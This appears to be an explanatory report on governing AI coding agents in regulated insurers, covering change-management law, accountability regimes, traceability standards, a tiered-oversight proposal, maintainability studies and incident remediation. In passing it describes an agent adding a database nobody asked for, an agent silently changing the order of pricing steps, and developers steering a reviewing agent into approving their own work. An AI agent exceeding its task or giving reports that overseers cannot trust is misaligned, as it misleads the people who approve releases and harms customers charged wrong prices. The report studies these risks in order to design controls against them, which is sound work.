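DORA requires a firm to record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to its IT systems. Article 17 of its technical standards, also on EUR-Lex, requires separation of duties, which means the functions that approve changes must be independent of those that request and implement them. The official reason, reprinted in Springlex's *Article 17 ICT change management* (2024), is to prevent conflicts of interest and have each change assessed objectively.

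The pricing department requests the discount change, and a developer and an agent implement it, so neither the department nor the developer should approve the release. A separate release team could approve it. The developer who started the agent counts as an implementer even if they wrote none of the code.

Article 16 requires the relevant business function to approve the requirements. Here that is the pricing department, so the pricing manager would approve the specification, including whether the discount or the floor applies first, before the release team approves the finished change.

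The standards do not settle whether a second agent could approve the change. An agent gains nothing from a release, so the conflict of interest lies with the people who control it. If the developers can edit the reviewing agent's instructions, they can make it approve their own work. A firm that wants to rely on such an agent should at least put a separate function in charge of it, and somebody in that function would still have to answer for the agent's decisions. This would fit the purpose of the rule, but no regulator has to accept it.

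Other parts of the technical standards affect how a firm uses agents:

- Users must be identifiable for what they do in IT systems. An agent that works under a developer's login blurs the record, so it should have its own identity, as Zafin's agents do.
- Firms must review source code with static and dynamic tests, which examine the code without running it and while it runs. The article doesn't require a person to read every line.
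- Test systems may normally hold only anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised customer data. An insurer that replays last year's real quotes through a new engine must either disguise them or get approval for that occasion and a limited period.
- Software that staff build outside the IT department falls under the same rules, in proportion to its risk. A pricing analyst who vibe codes a premium calculator is not exempt.

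American financial-reporting law leads to similar controls less directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its accounts, and requires management to assess its controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside auditor also gives an opinion on those controls. An insurer's accounts include premium income, so the pricing engine may fall within the controls.

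The Act doesn't mention changes to code, but auditors examine them because an unauthorised change could corrupt the figures. They typically pick a sample of the year's changes and ask for the request, test results and approval for each. They also check that developers can't release their own code. This suggests that an agent's account should not be able to both write and release code. A developer who can write code through an agent's account and release it through their own would also defeat the control.

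### Named senior managers

In Britain, each senior manager of a bank or insurer has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager, but it has to show that they failed to take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in their position.

In 2018, before coding agents, the bank TSB moved to a new IT platform, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB got enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the platform. Nobody expected Abarca to read the supplier's code, but he needed to do more than accept the supplier's word. By analogy, an agent's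 report that all tests passed would be a weak defence if the manager had never asked who wrote the tests and what they covered.

The regime has so far remained in place despite the arrival of agents. The FCA published *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* in July 2026. Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026) reports the review's conclusion that the framework, including the senior managers regime, "remains sound". CMS's *The Mills Review* (2026) reports a warning that the framework may come under strain as AI becomes more autonomous. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) expects the FCA to clarify how the regime applies to autonomous AI. The review is mainly about AI that advises customers and acts for them, so applying it to agents that write a firm's software is again an inference.

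### Guidance on models

Bank regulators also issue guidance on model risk, the risk of loss from relying on a faulty quantitative model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other American agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software without such theory.

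This boundary would separate parts of the same pricing engine. Actuaries use statistical models to set the rating factors for age and area, but the discount and the floor are arithmetic. An insurer that borrowed the guidance would check the factors closely but could ignore the order of the steps, which caused some of Australia's most expensive pricing errors.

The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls. The agencies plan to ask for information on such models, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026). Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

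The PRA goes slightly further in its principles for British banks. It asks them to consider similar controls for important rule-based calculations that don't count as models, and to make a senior manager accountable for model risk. The principles don't apply to insurers, but their wider scope suits a pricing engine better.

### Rules on insurance prices

The EU AI Act classes AI systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. It does not list car and home insurance, so the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to the home-and-car discount even if an AI system set the price. Those duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Before the change became law, Peter Norwood of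 the campaign group Finance Watch told Euronews (2025) that people could pay higher premiums based on their predicted health without knowing it.

A health insurer's pricing engine is probably not an AI system merely because an agent wrote its code. Under the Act, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, while an engine that multiplies a base rate by fixed factors only follows instructions. The Act's preamble excludes software that runs on rules "defined solely by natural persons", so one could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply if the specification omits the order of two steps and the agent chooses it. This seems the weaker reading, since the definition depends on how the system works and not on who wrote it. An insurer can avoid the dispute by having somebody approve every business rule.

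In the United States, older rules on rates matter more for the discount. Most states require car and home insurers to file their rates with the regulator, and some insurers must wait for approval. The insurer then has to charge what it filed. These filings often set out the calculation step by step. Where they do, an agent that switches the order of the discount and the floor makes the insurer charge an unfiled rate, even if the new order is cheaper for customers.

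Newer state rules deal with AI that makes or supports insurance decisions. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin saying that insurers should have a written programme for governing such systems, and many states have since issued it in some form. Colorado has rules to prevent insurers from discriminating unfairly through outside consumer data and algorithms, and in October 2025 it extended their governance requirements from life insurance to private car and health insurance. A fixed discount for holding two policies is unlikely to raise these issues, but an agent could raise them by adding a purchased data source to the engine.

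### Medical devices and aircraft

Financial rules give little guidance on how to connect a requirement to the code that meets it, while medical devices and aviation have long had detailed standards for this.

Medical-device makers commonly follow IEC 62304, which sorts software into three classes by the harm a failure could cause. The maker must be able to trace requirements to tests. If it relies on software to control a hazard, it must also show which part of the software does so and how it verified that part. An insulin pump maker, for example, might trace the danger of an overdose to a maximum dose, then to the code that enforces it, and then to a test that requests too much insulin.

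Aviation's main standard, DO-178C, goes further. It has five levels of software. The highest, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and the fourth has 26. Developers trace each requirement to more detailed requirements, source code and tests, and they trace the code back to a requirement. If an agent added a database that nobody had asked for, as happened in the experiment by Konrad and colleagues, the backward trace would reveal it.

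An insurer could trace its pricing rules in the same way. A line in the specification that says to apply the price floor before the discount would link to the code for that step and to the test that checks it. Tracing finds requirements without code and code without requirements, but if the specification doesn't state the order of the steps, the price can be wrong even when the trace is complete.

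In aviation, developers who use a tool to skip or automate a required step without verifying the result must qualify the tool, which means showing that they can rely on it. An agent that writes code therefore needs qualification only if the team wants to skip some of the verification because it trusts the agent. For the most critical software, qualifying a tool takes about as much rigour as developing the flight software itself. A language model that varies its output would be very hard to qualify, so in practice an agent can reduce the work of writing the code but not the work of verifying it.

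Medical-device makers first consider how they use the tool. The quality standard ISO 13485, which American device rules have incorporated since February 2026, requires makers to validate software used in their quality system before they first use it and, as appropriate, after changes, with effort that should match the risk. If a maker relies on an agent to review code or run tests, the rule probably covers the agent, and a new version of the underlying model may require revalidation. Insurers can adopt the aviation approach more easily because it doesn't require anyone to validate the model. A team needs more evidence about an agent the more it relies on the agent's output without checking it.

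### A proposal for three tiers of oversight

A firm that applied aviation's level of scrutiny to every change would lose much of the speed that agents offer. Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, proposes to match the scrutiny to the risk. Kang works at the cloud company DoiT International and designed the scheme around the Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI. It classifies each task by four risk dimensions:

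| Dimension | Possible values | Change to the discount order |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory impact | Strategic, non-strategic | Depends on the insurer's own list of strategic functions |
| Customer proximity | Direct, indirect, internal | Direct |
| Reversibility | Irreversible, partial, full | Partial: staff can restore the old code, but customers have already paid |
| Data sensitivity | Personal, business, public | Business, if the agent works only with invented customers |

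"Strategic" functions are those for which a regulator requires human oversight. In Thailand they include approving credit, opening accounts and approving transfers. Kang's examples don't include insurance pricing, so the insurer would have to decide for itself whether pricing is strategic.

The classification leads to one of three tiers, each with its own evidence:

| Tier | What people do | Evidence includes |
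|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, and approve the release | Who reviewed it and when, what they changed, their reasons, and a signed authorisation |
| 2 | Approve the release | A record of how the agent produced the code, test results, security scans and the approval |
| 3 | Step in only if monitoring finds a problem | Test results, the release record and monitoring data |

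If the insurer lists pricing as strategic, the change to the discount order goes to tier 1, where a person reviews the plan before the agent writes the code. That review is the best time to ask whether the floor comes before or after the discount. Otherwise the change goes to tier 2 because it affects customers directly. In tier 2, the agent chooses the order, writes the code and tests it, and a person sees the result only at release. Only tier 1 requires the approver to record reasons, so after a tier 2 release the insurer might not be able to show the reason for that order.

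Kang claims that the procedure is fail-safe, so that a task with an uncertain classification goes to a stricter tier. The printed algorithm doesn't do this. It stops at the first rule that applies:

1. If the task is strategic, return tier 1.
2. If it affects customers directly, return tier 2.
3. If it affects them indirectly and involves personal data or can't be reversed, return tier 2.
4. If confidence in the classification is too low, return tier 1.
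5. If strategic code is one step away in the map of how programs depend on each other, return tier 1. If it is further away, return tier 2.
6. Otherwise, return tier 3.

Suppose the insurer's list doesn't make clear whether pricing is strategic, so the algorithm marks the task as non-strategic with low confidence. Step 2 returns tier 2, and the algorithm never reaches the confidence check in step 4. An equally uncertain internal task would go to tier 1.

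This also contradicts Kang's claim that higher risk never leads to weaker oversight. The claim can fail even when confidence is high. An internal program one step away from strategic code goes to tier 1, but if the same program also affects customers directly, it goes to tier 2, where oversight is weaker. An internal task that irreversibly deletes personal data can end up in tier 3, because the algorithm considers reversibility and data sensitivity only for tasks that affect customers indirectly.

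The first two faults are easy to repair. The algorithm could apply every rule and return the strictest resulting tier. The third needs an extra rule for internal tasks. Even a repaired version would fail if somebody confidently entered the wrong information, as Kang acknowledges.

The rule for relaxing oversight is also weak. A type of task can move to a lower tier after at least 20 consecutive releases without a problem, if reviewers reject fewer than 5% of changes, monitoring finds no anomalies and the compliance department agrees. But if one release in ten has a fault, there is a 12% chance of 20 good ones in a row. Faults can also go unnoticed, as the "cup" at Insurance Australia Limited did for years. A reviewer who approves everything without looking would also meet the condition on rejections.

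Kang estimates that the scheme keeps 84–97% of the speed of agents without such oversight, with a central estimate of 91%. This comes from assumptions and not from measurement. In the central case, 70% of tasks are in tier 3 at 98% of full speed, 20% are in tier 2 at 85%, and 10% are in tier 1 at 55%. Kang takes the weighted average of these speeds. If the shares refer to tasks of equal size, however, one should add up the time they take:

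1 / (0.7/0.98 + 0.2/0.85 + 0.1/0.55) = 0.88

The same correction changes the full range to 78–96%. The mix of tasks matters more. For example, a pricing team with 30% of its tasks in tier 1, 50% in tier 2 and only 20% in tier 3 would keep about 75% at the same speeds.

No firm has reported using the scheme and no regulator has endorsed it, but its basic idea is sound. DORA also requires testing in proportion to how critical a system is. An insurer could adopt the tiers if it fixed the algorithm and listed as strategic every change that can alter a price.

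### Whether a signature is more than a formality

All these arrangements end with somebody's approval. If agents produce 60 changes a day and one person has to approve them all, that person will sign many without examining them. Critics can fairly say that such a signature provides somebody to blame without making the software safer. The software may even become less safe if colleagues check less carefully because they assume that the approver has checked.

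One reply is that senior people have long signed for work they could not check themselves. A chief executive certifies accounts without adding up the figures, and is partly vouching for the system of controls that produced them, which they can examine. Similarly, under the British regime, regulators judge whether a manager took reasonable steps, which can include sampling, independent tests and relying on good staff. On this view, a manager can be accountable for 60 changes a day without reading any of them.

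Defenders can also argue that someone who may lose their career over a pricing error has a reason to pay for better tests, slow down releases or refuse a change. This works only if they have the power to do those things. If Insurance Australia Limited had required one of the staff who objected to the cup to sign for it, the signature alone would not have changed the outcome.

The Federal Reserve's guidance on models contains a useful test for code reviewers, although it was not written for code. It calls for "effective challenge" by people with enough expertise to criticise the work, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to bring about change. A developer who approves code in an unfamiliar language because it looks right lacks the expertise. The developer who started the agent lacks the independence, and a junior tester whom managers can overrule lacks the standing.

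*Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (Acharya, 2025) quotes a stricter rule from the developer Simon Willison, who never commits production code that he couldn't explain. This rule would forbid approving generated code blindly, but it wouldn't catch the discount error, because a developer can explain the order of two steps without knowing what the insurer promised its customers.

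A signature therefore provides real accountability only if the signer could have found out that the statement they signed was false, and could have stopped the release. "I approve this change" is too broad for any one person at an insurer. It would be better to divide it:

- The pricing manager confirms that the discount comes after the floor, and that a customer with a $100 premium and a $95 floor should pay $90.
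- An engineer outside the team that made the change confirms that the tests cover this rule and that the released code is the code that passed them.
- The senior manager confirms that nobody can release a price change without both of these approvals, and that somebody regularly checks whether they mean anything.

As a final check, an insurer could occasionally add a faulty change to the approval queue, with a safeguard that stops it from reaching customers, and record whether the approver rejects it. If approvers pass 17 out of 20 such changes, their signatures are mostly a formality, and the insurer can give them fewer changes to approve or more time for each.

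## Keeping generated code maintainable for years

When the insurer releases the home-and-car discount, its tests and approvals show that the software is correct on that day. Six months later, the discount must also cover pet insurance, and a developer or an agent has to change code that someone else produced. The software's maintainability is how easily and safely people or agents can understand it and make such changes.

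### Technical debt and lost understanding

Software can be correct and still be hard to maintain. Suppose an agent writes the 10% discount into three parts of the code. Every customer pays the right price, but raising the discount to 12% takes three edits, and a developer who misses one creates a pricing error. Conversely, an engine that applies the discount and the floor in the wrong order may be so clearly organised that a developer can correct it in minutes.

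Code quality scores only estimate maintainability. CodeHealth, a commercial score, rates each file from 1 to 10 and deducts points for patterns that make code harder to follow. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) uses it to supplement a more direct measure, the time a new developer needs to change the code. Such scores may still matter when agents do the work. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 pull requests by agents, links the score to the number of tokens an agent uses to review a change.

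Technical debt is a shortcut in the design or code that saves time now but makes later changes take more work. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with borrowing in 1992. The three copies of the discount are technical debt because they make a little extra work for the insurer each time the discount changes.

A firm can also lose its understanding of a system that works well, which researchers call cognitive debt. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, cite a working definition of cognitive debt as the gap between what people understand about the software and what they need to understand to do their work. The discount might be in one tidy table, with no technical debt, while nobody at the insurer knows which other calculations use that table. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) distinguishes this from intent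 debt, the loss of the reasons behind a design, such as why caravan policies don't count.

An agent can merge the three copies of the discount, but tidying the code doesn't reduce cognitive debt. The agent can also explain the code to a developer, though one practitioner quoted in the same paper warned that a plausible explanation from an AI doesn't necessarily give a person lasting understanding.

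### When other people change the code

Borg and colleagues tested maintainability in a late 2024 experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, either with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, new participants received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The time they took and the quality of their code did not differ significantly between solutions written with AI and those written without it. AI had cut the median time in the first phase by 30.7%, so it apparently saved time without making the next developer's work harder.

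This is the best evidence that AI-assisted code need not be harder for people to change, but it covers only one later change to each solution, and most of the assistants predate coding agents. The first group wrote the code with the assistant, so they probably shaped its structure more than someone who delegates the whole task would.

Oertel and colleagues studied how well people understand code they write with a chatbot. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and developers. Each wrote one short piece of Java code alone and another with a chatbot. The researchers then planted errors in the code and asked participants to find them. On average, participants finished 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written alone. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

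The chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, and each task involved a single function. Participants looked for the errors soon after writing the code. After a year, they might also have forgotten the code they wrote themselves, so the gap could shrink. The gap could also be wider with agents. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54 students built a website, and those who used a coding agent remembered much less about their code than those who used a chatbot.

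### What happens in real projects

Repository studies can follow code for months, while experiments last hours. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Most of the adopters began using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and the data run to August 2025.

| Outcome after adopting Cursor | Average change | Statistically significant |
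|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added per month | +29% | Yes |
| Warnings from automatic code checks | +30% | Yes |
| Complexity of the code | +42% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | No |

The gain in speed lasted only about two months, but warnings and complexity stayed high. Much of the rise in complexity comes from there being more code. After adjusting more fully for each project's growth, He and colleagues attribute a rise in complexity of about 9% to Cursor itself.

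Technical debt seems to explain only part of why the gain in speed disappeared. He and colleagues find that more complex projects later add code more slowly, but they estimate that complexity would have to rise about fourfold to cancel the whole gain. They think that many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and used it less. Larsen and Moghaddam's later study of Java projects found little structural damage after projects adopted agents, so the results for Cursor may reflect the early tools, the languages studied or the measures used.

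*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code after teams accepted them, in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written lines about as often as human-written ones, but agent-written code needed fixes at a 46% higher rate. The maintenance burden of agent-written code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review. This is a correlation, and projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways.

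These results depend heavily on method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. When they treated every line as independent evidence, code from the autonomous agent Devin seemed to need changing sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. But one commit often changes many lines in the same project, and when they allowed for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference. Code from agents that developers supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

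Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's method to their own data. They too found no overall difference in how soon lines changed. Whether agent-written code needed more fixes, however, depended on how they classified each change's purpose. Xia and Miller's classification agreed closely with a person's on a sample of 100 commits, so the higher rate of fixes may be real, but it needs confirmation.

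Survival is also an ambiguous measure of maintainability. A line of code may last for years because it is right, because nobody has needed to change it, or because nobody dares to change it. By this measure, the unexplained product-code limit of 900 in the insurer's old engine would count as a success.

### When agents build on agents' code

If agents make most future changes, it matters more how well they can extend code that agents have written. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems, each with three to eight rounds of new requirements, for 196 rounds in total. The agents chose their own structure at the start, had to build on it, and never saw the tests. No agent passed every round of any problem, and the best, using GPT 5.5, passed 14.8% of rounds. This measure is strict because a round counts only if all tests from earlier rounds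 still pass.

The benchmark also measures two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or follow known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the extent to which complexity collects in a few large functions. To calculate it, the researchers give each function a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through the function, which grows with each added condition. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with complexity above 10.

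Suppose a pricing engine has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, for a mass of 160, and eight small functions, each with a complexity of 5 and 16 lines, for a mass of 20 each. Erosion is 160/320, or 0.50. An agent adds pet insurance by putting more conditions in the large function, which grows to a complexity of 20 and 121 lines. Its mass rises to 220, and erosion to 220/380, or 0.58. If the agent had written a ninth small function instead, erosion would have fallen to 160/340, or 0.47.

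Erosion rose over the rounds in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight rounds. Telling agents to avoid wasteful code made the first version much cleaner, but the code usually still got worse from round to round.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page has results for newer models, up to November 2026:

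| Model or comparison | Rounds passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 473 open-source projects | Not tested | 0.34 | 0.19 |

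GPT-6 Astra's best result is 32 rounds, only three more than GPT 5.5's. Its code is much less verbose, and at extra-high effort its verbosity score is slightly below the average for open-source projects, though the scoring rules may have changed since Orlanski and colleagues measured those projects. Both newer models wrote better-structured code with more reasoning effort, but each round cost about three to four times as much. Erosion is still well above the open-source projects' average. Some of that difference may come from the type of software, because the open-source projects include large, mature frameworks, while the agents wrote small programs from scratch.

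High erosion doesn't prove that the next change will fail. Patel, Hou and colleagues tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) by removing functions from real projects and having agents rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the existing tests, then gave an agent the same follow-up task on the human-written and agent-written versions. Agents usually did worse on the agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points, although they did equally well or better in four of 16 comparisons. The models included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both from 2025. Traditional measures of complexity and size mostly didn't explain the difference. The clearest warning sign was a subtle change in how the rewritten code checked its inputs or handled errors.

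Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used newer models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. The agents made the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from code that the agents had already changed themselves. From their own code, they solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks. The gap grew to 14 points when all earlier tests also had to pass:

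| State of the agents' earlier code | Tasks | Success from developers' code | Success from agents' own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9% is low partly because an agent counted as successful only if it also repaired the old failures, which it hadn't been asked to do. But even when only the new task was counted, agents were 7.6 points less likely to solve it if the code they inherited had such failures. When the inherited code had none, they did about as well on their own code as on the developers'.

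The last result seems to conflict with the experiment by Patel and colleagues, where agents did worse on code that had passed its tests. The tests may explain the difference. Changes to input checks and error handling change what the software does, and the tests that Patel and colleagues used evidently didn't catch them all. If so, both studies suggest that agents harm later work mainly through undetected errors and less through untidy code. For an insurer, this is a reason to turn each business rule into a conformance test and run all of the tests after every change. However, three small changes to a project are much less than ten years of changes to a pricing engine, and untidy code may have effects that appear only later.

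### The cost over ten years

Even a small loss of maintainability can cancel what an agent saves on building software, because most software costs more to change over its life than to build. Suppose a system costs 100 to build and 50 a year to change for ten years, or 500 in changes. An agent that cuts the cost of building to 40 saves 60. If its code makes every change 12% more expensive, the changes cost 560, which cancels the saving.

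The result is different if agents make changes cheaper too. In the earlier example, an agent reduced the work on one pricing change by 27%. Applying the same reduction to every change gives the last two rows:

| Case | Building | Changes over ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 100 | 500 | 600 |
| Agent builds, changes cost the same | 40 | 500 | 540 |
| Agent builds, changes cost 12% more | 40 | 560 | 600 |
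| Agents also make changes 27% cheaper | 40 | 365 | 405 |
| The same, but harder code adds 12% to changes | 40 | 409 | 449 |

If agents make changes at the lower cost, the code would have to make each change 53% more expensive to cancel the saving. But technical debt can also build up, as it did in SlopCodeBench, and make changes more expensive each year. If people make the changes at the old cost, a compound increase of 2.5% a year would cancel the saving from a cheaper build. With agents at the lower cost, it would take about 9% a year.

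Hard-to-change code also affects only part of the cost of a change. If coding is 30% of that cost and nothing else is affected, coding has to become 40% more expensive before the whole change costs 12% more. Review and testing would probably slow down too, which would bring the threshold below 40%.

Nobody has measured these rates over several years of work by agents. The closest figure comes from Pan and colleagues, who compared tasks in which agents passed all tests from both starting points. Agents used about 3% more tokens on their own code, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The disadvantage of working on their own code appeared in the tasks they failed. In a pricing engine, an unnoticed failure can lead to remediation, which the sum leaves out.

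An insurer can estimate how quickly its code is becoming less maintainable by repeating one trial change, such as adding a discount for a new product, on a copy of the engine every year. If the same agent uses more tokens or breaks more tests each year, the code is getting harder to change. Using the same model each time matters because a better model could hide the decline.

### Whether agents make maintainability unnecessary

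Some people think that maintainability will soon stop mattering. In *Open Questions About the Future of Software Engineering*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that technical debt is becoming cheaper to fix because AI can refactor the code. He also thinks that reading generated code matters less now that people can ask a model about it. One could go further and argue that tidy code matters less when agents maintain it, because their time costs less than developers' time. If an agent can regenerate the whole engine from its specification whenever something changes, the firm needs to maintain only the specification and the tests, and can treat the code as disposable.

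Some evidence supports this. Agents did as well on their own code as on developers' code when their own had passed its earlier tests. They can also rewrite software very cheaply. Claude Code did so with the shopping-mall system, but its version left out many of the old system's rules.

Agents also don't always refactor code, even when they are able to. The agents in SlopCodeBench were free to reorganise their code in any round, but in most runs the code got steadily worse. Their standard instructions were only to solve the problem, so a firm that gives an agent regular clean-up tasks may get better results.

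Handing all maintenance to agents can also increase cognitive debt. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes teams that give each bug back to the AI and rerun the tests without learning how the code works. This keeps the software working but makes the team more dependent on the agent. *Skills for the future software profession* (2026) warns that developers may accept generated code without knowing "which business rules must always hold". Developers who don't know these rules can't tell whether the specification is complete enough to regenerate the code.

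### Regenerating a pricing engine

Regulated pricing is a hard test for disposable code, because every version must produce the right price for every customer. If an agent regenerates the whole pricing engine to change the pet-insurance discount, it puts every price at risk, whereas a developer's edit would mainly affect the prices that depend on that discount. The insurer therefore has to compare the new engine with the old one as thoroughly as in a migration. If one premium in a thousand differs in a portfolio of a million policies, the insurer has 1,000 differences to explain. An agent can group them by cause, but somebody must decide which engine is right.

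Old policies add a second difficulty. Suppose the insurer raises the home-and-car discount from 10% to 12% on 1 September and regenerates the engine from a specification that contains only the new rule. In October, a customer whose policy began in June asks for a new copy of the premium calculation. The customer's premium was £412.25 after the other discounts, so the right price before tax is still £371.03, but the new engine gives £362.78. The specification must therefore keep every rule that still applies to any customer, with its dates, and the tests must cover both old and new rules.

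The insurer may also have to explain a premium years after charging it. Insurance Australia Limited's "cup" affected renewals for more than five years, and the court ruled on it about four years after that. If the company had regenerated its engine every month, investigators would have had more than 60 versions to examine. The insurer can't use a regenerated engine to show how an earlier one reached its price, even if both follow the same specification. It therefore has to keep each version it used, along with the settings and the customer's details.

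To explain how it calculated a premium, an insurer needs good records more than tidy code. An agent can rerun a stored version of the code, however untidy, and trace the calculation step by step. If the result matches what the customer paid, the insurer has a reliable explanation of the calculation, though the reasons for the rule may still be missing.

Disposable code is therefore a reasonable choice for the quote screens, where small differences do little harm and errors are easy to reverse. Using it for the premium calculation moves much of the maintenance from the code to the specification, the tests and the records of old rules. Agents can help keep these up to date too, but a rule missing from any of them could affect every new version of the engine. An insurer with a working, well-tested calculation will usually do better to have agents make small changes to it and tidy it occasionally.

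## Running AI-built software and handling its failures

However an insurer maintains its pricing engine, somebody has to release each new version and deal with whatever goes wrong. Operations staff have often run software they didn't write, but they could usually phone the developer who did. If an agent wrote the pet-insurance change and the reviewer only skimmed it, there may be nobody who understands it well enough to help them.

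### Releasing a change and taking it back

Teams use five practices to limit the damage from a bad change. The person on call is the one who has to respond when the software fails, at any hour.

| Practice | What staff do | What they need if nobody on call wrote or read the code |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Use the new version for 5% of quotes, then 25%, then all | A list of which prices should change, and for whom |
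| Monitoring | Record errors, response times and premiums | Measures that the team chose from the specification before the release |
| Alerts | Have a program call the person on duty when a measure passes a limit | A note for each alert on what it means and whom to ask |
| Rollback | Put the previous version back | The old version with its settings, and proof that the rollback works |
| Incident review | Work out afterwards what happened and how to prevent it | The agent's instructions and logs, because there is no author to question |

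A staged release limits how many customers a bad version can reach, but takes longer to reveal a rare error. Suppose an insurer gives 10,000 quotes a day and the new version crashes on one in 1,000. If 5% of quotes use the new version, the chance of at least one crash is 39% on the first day and 86% within four days. A full release would crash about ten times on the first day.

Rollback is simple only if the new version has made no lasting changes. If it altered how the database stores discounts, for example, the old version may be unable to read the new records. A developer who wrote the change would probably remember this, but when an agent wrote it, the team should test the rollback on a copy of the database before the release.

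More changes put more strain on all five practices. At Spotify, AI helped more than double the number of code changes merged each month. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company responded by changing its testing, rollback capacity and observability (how well staff can tell from outside what the software is doing).

### Failures that nobody notices

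Customers notice an outage within minutes. When Amazon's shop failed in early March 2026, more than 22,000 users reported it to an outage-tracking site, according to Fortune (2026). But a quote with the wrong price looks ordinary, triggers no error message and usually draws no complaint.

ASIC measured how long the 11 Australian insurers took to identify suspected pricing failures. The figures cover the 423 reports from October 2021 to April 2023 that gave the necessary dates:

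| Time taken to identify the breach | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 109 | 26% |
| 31–90 days | 172 | 41% |
| 91 days to a year | 79 | 19% |
| Longer | 63 | 15% |

The median delay was 52 days, but 35 breaches had run for more than five years. An error that overcharges another 1,000 customers each week would affect about 7,400 in 52 days and 260,000 in five years. The figures probably understate the delay, because they leave out errors that insurers haven't found yet. Some of the breaches that insurers identified between 2018 and October 2021 had lasted more than ten years.

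ASIC warns insurers not to rely on complaints to find discount errors, because customers usually can't see which discount the insurer applied or which one it owed them. Eight of the 11 insurers found that even their own employees or associates had probably missed out on discounts without noticing.

Software can fail silently even when its calculations are correct. Westpac General Insurance sold more than 7,000 customers two or more concurrent policies for the same property. Each policy could have had the correct price, so a test of the premium formula would not have revealed the duplicates. The remediation came to A$11 million, and a court ordered Westpac to pay an A$15 million penalty. The court found that the bank lacked adequate procedures to prevent duplicates, detect them, and check whether those controls worked.

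Detecting a failure also achieves little if nobody acts on it. In a few cases, insurers had identified a likely pricing failure earlier and done little or nothing about it.

### Why a rollback doesn't repay anyone

Rolling back the pricing engine corrects future quotes, but not the premiums customers have already paid, the certificates they hold, or any renewal price calculated from an incorrect price the previous year. The insurer needs remediation for these, which ASIC defines as investigating the scope and cause of a failure and returning customers, as closely as possible, to the position they would otherwise have been in.

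Suppose the engine applied a 10% discount before a $95 price floor for three years. The insurer then has to:

1. Find when the error began, which versions of the engine contained it, and which sales channels used them.
2. List everyone affected, including customers who have since left.
3. Recalculate what each customer should have paid.
4. Repay the difference, with interest and taxes.
5. Correct any later prices that depended on the wrong ones, and report the breach to the regulator if it is significant.

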